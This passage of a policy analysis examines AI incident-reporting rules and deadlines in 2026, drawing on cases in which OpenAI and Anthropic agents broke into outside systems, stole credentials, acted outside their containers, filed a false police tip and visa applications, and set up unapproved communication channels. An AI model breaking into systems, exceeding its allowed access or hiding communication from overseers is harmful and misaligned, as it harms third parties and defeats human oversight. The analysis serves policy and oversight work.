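In the Hugging Face case, an internal research model did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. Although the test version of Sol ran with reduced safeguards, its involvement makes it much easier to argue that the Act applied. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act didn't apply. The EU might then have had to rely on the Code, whose signatories promise to report incidents during development too.

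The Medicare break-in may be an example of this, since the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. The break-in may not have been a *serious* cybersecurity breach either, because the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records. Nobody was hurt, so California's law probably didn't apply. Australia is taking advice on whether anyone committed an offence, and it plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

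Anthropic's three break-ins also fell outside SB 53, according to Mission Local. The EU Code's five-day deadline is more likely to apply to them. Anthropic has signed the Code, and if it learned of its models' involvement between 23 and 30 July, a report was due between 28 July and 4 August. Casar asked Anthropic how often its internal models had acted outside their containers in the past year, and whether it had told any government body. He wrote that its reply did not address the question.

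The false tip and the visa applications almost certainly triggered no AI reporting duty. Nobody was injured, and neither fits easily into the EU's list of harms. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like the "control incidents" in the federal guide, but that guide is voluntary and came out a week after Anthropic told the State Department about the applications. The White House's demand for immediate disclosure also came after the notices.

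### What a 72-hour deadline would have saved

If a law had required developers to report every incident within 72 hours of detection, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare incident by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. Anthropic would have had to report the false tip by 1 October, six days sooner than it did, and the three break-ins at most four days sooner. The Hugging Face notice would have come no earlier.

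California's 15-day deadline would have made less difference. The Medicare report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email, but Anthropic could have waited until 13 October to report the tip, almost a week longer than it did.

Even with a 72-hour deadline, Services Australia would have heard of the break-in 57 days after it happened, and the Philadelphia police would have waited 75 days to hear about the tip. Better monitoring could have saved more time. If Anthropic had checked a week's test records every Monday, it could have found the tip on 20 July and told the police by 23 July, 76 days earlier than it did. Weekly checks of billions of runs would cost money and have to be mostly automated. But both companies found these incidents once they searched, so the evidence had been in their records for weeks or months.

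### What the developers promise

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting model misalignment, along with six reports. The framework sorts cases into tracks, and those that affect outsiders go on the "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware. The six reports came from faster tracks, and none appeared to mention the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed to Services Australia six days earlier.

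There is a good reason to put incidents that affect other people on the slowest track for publication. A public report could show criminals how to use a weakness before the victim has repaired it. That doesn't justify any delay in telling the victim privately. OpenAI could publish slowly and still promise to notify victims within, say, 24 hours of finding out. A fixed deadline would help because "as soon as possible" sets no limit, and the company has already taken 29 days over one email.

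OpenAI has said more about who reviews an incident than about who must report it. Its board-level Safety and Security Committee oversaw the Hugging Face review. Once the review was complete, the findings were to go to that committee and to the internal Safety Advisory Group. Neither arrangement would have helped in May, when the warning did not reach anyone outside the team that saw it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI had said it was still improving its protocols for AI safety incidents.

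Albanese said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted to him that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch". It would help to specify which employee decides that an outsider must be told, how many hours that person has, and who decides if they are away. The nuclear industry's rule for suspect parts already covers much of this by setting a deadline for informing a responsible officer.

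Reporter.gr says Anthropic plans to report new cases of unintended behaviour as it finds them, but mentions no time limit. Casar asked what internal rules govern when staff must escalate an incident to the company's leaders and report it to victims and the government. He counted this among the questions Anthropic had failed to answer fully.

The White House accord, which both companies signed in late September, has no known reporting deadline either. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives as endorsing industry self-regulation over government oversight. Anthropic found the false police tip the week the companies signed the accord and told the police nine days later.

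### GovAI's case for wider reporting

In September 2026, the think tank GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on how to fix these gaps. Its seven recommendations include mandatory reporting of near misses, coverage of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and a trial of safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of what they report.

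The recommendation to cover training, testing and internal use has the best support from the events of 2026. All the incidents above happened while the developers were testing or using models internally, so a law limited to public use of released models might not have covered any of them. Any exception for structured tests should end when an agent reaches somebody else's system.

Near misses are harder to write a reporting rule for. The unauthorized messages that OpenAI's team noticed in late May are the best argument for including them. If the company had reported the messages within 15 days, the government would have known about them by mid-June, about four weeks before the Hugging Face breach. But the team didn't see why the messages mattered, and a duty to report "near misses" wouldn't have helped them see it. A rule that named the behaviour, such as agents setting up a communication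 channel that nobody approved, would have been more likely to prompt a report.

Wider reporting rules also mean more paperwork. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. If near misses were a hundred times as common (an invented ratio), the same review would have produced 300 more reports. An official who spent 20 minutes on each would need 100 hours to read them, which is manageable for one company's reports. But a vague definition of a near miss could easily produce thousands.

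Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the work of reporting. Developers would report regularly on their unreleased models. If an urgent report would interfere with containing an incident, the company would first send a simple notice, then provide the details after resolving the incident. They think that only a small group of severe incidents needs a rapid report, and that a breach like Hugging Face's may not be in it.

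A delay was reasonable for the full account, which OpenAI published on 26 August. It is harder to justify for the first notice, because Hugging Face was dealing with stolen credentials and didn't know who had them. Regulators could wait a month for an analysis of why the agents acted as they did, but Hugging Face needed to be told within hours. Reporting laws should set separate deadlines for the first notice and the full account. The state AI laws don't require developers to tell victims at all.

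Several of GovAI's other recommendations also affect timing. With more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, Hugging Face could have learned before 20 July whose agents they were. Rules on preserving data would also matter, because OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because it still had records that were almost two months old. GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious cases, and METR has called for them too, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An investigator with the power to ask what the company knew could settle the dispute over May.

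Developers' fear of legal trouble is well founded. After OpenAI's disclosure, California's Attorney General announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded the company's records. Companies that disclosed nothing faced neither, though KQED points out that they may still have had incidents. Meta, which KQED had listed among them, has since reported unauthorized access by its own models.

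Safe harbours are meant to encourage developers to report incidents by giving them legal protection. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed them for a mandatory reporting system. For a voluntary system, it suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. The deposit would have to be very large to matter to a company like OpenAI, so legal protection is probably the stronger incentive.

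A safe harbour could let a careless company escape responsibility for damage by reporting it quickly. It should therefore stop plaintiffs and prosecutors from using the report itself, but leave them free to prove the same facts from logs, emails and witnesses. Hugging Face could then still seek compensation for its costs, and Australia could still prosecute any offence. Companies' lawyers may find this protection too limited, since opponents could learn from a report where to look for evidence. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot makes sense because nobody yet knows how much protection would persuade a developer to report.

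Lawmakers could also limit the protection to incidents that a developer reports to the authorities and the victim within 72 hours of detection. Under that rule, OpenAI could have gained the protection for the Hugging Face breach by sending a regulator the facts it published on 21 July. Its email about the Medicare portal would have missed the deadline by almost four weeks.
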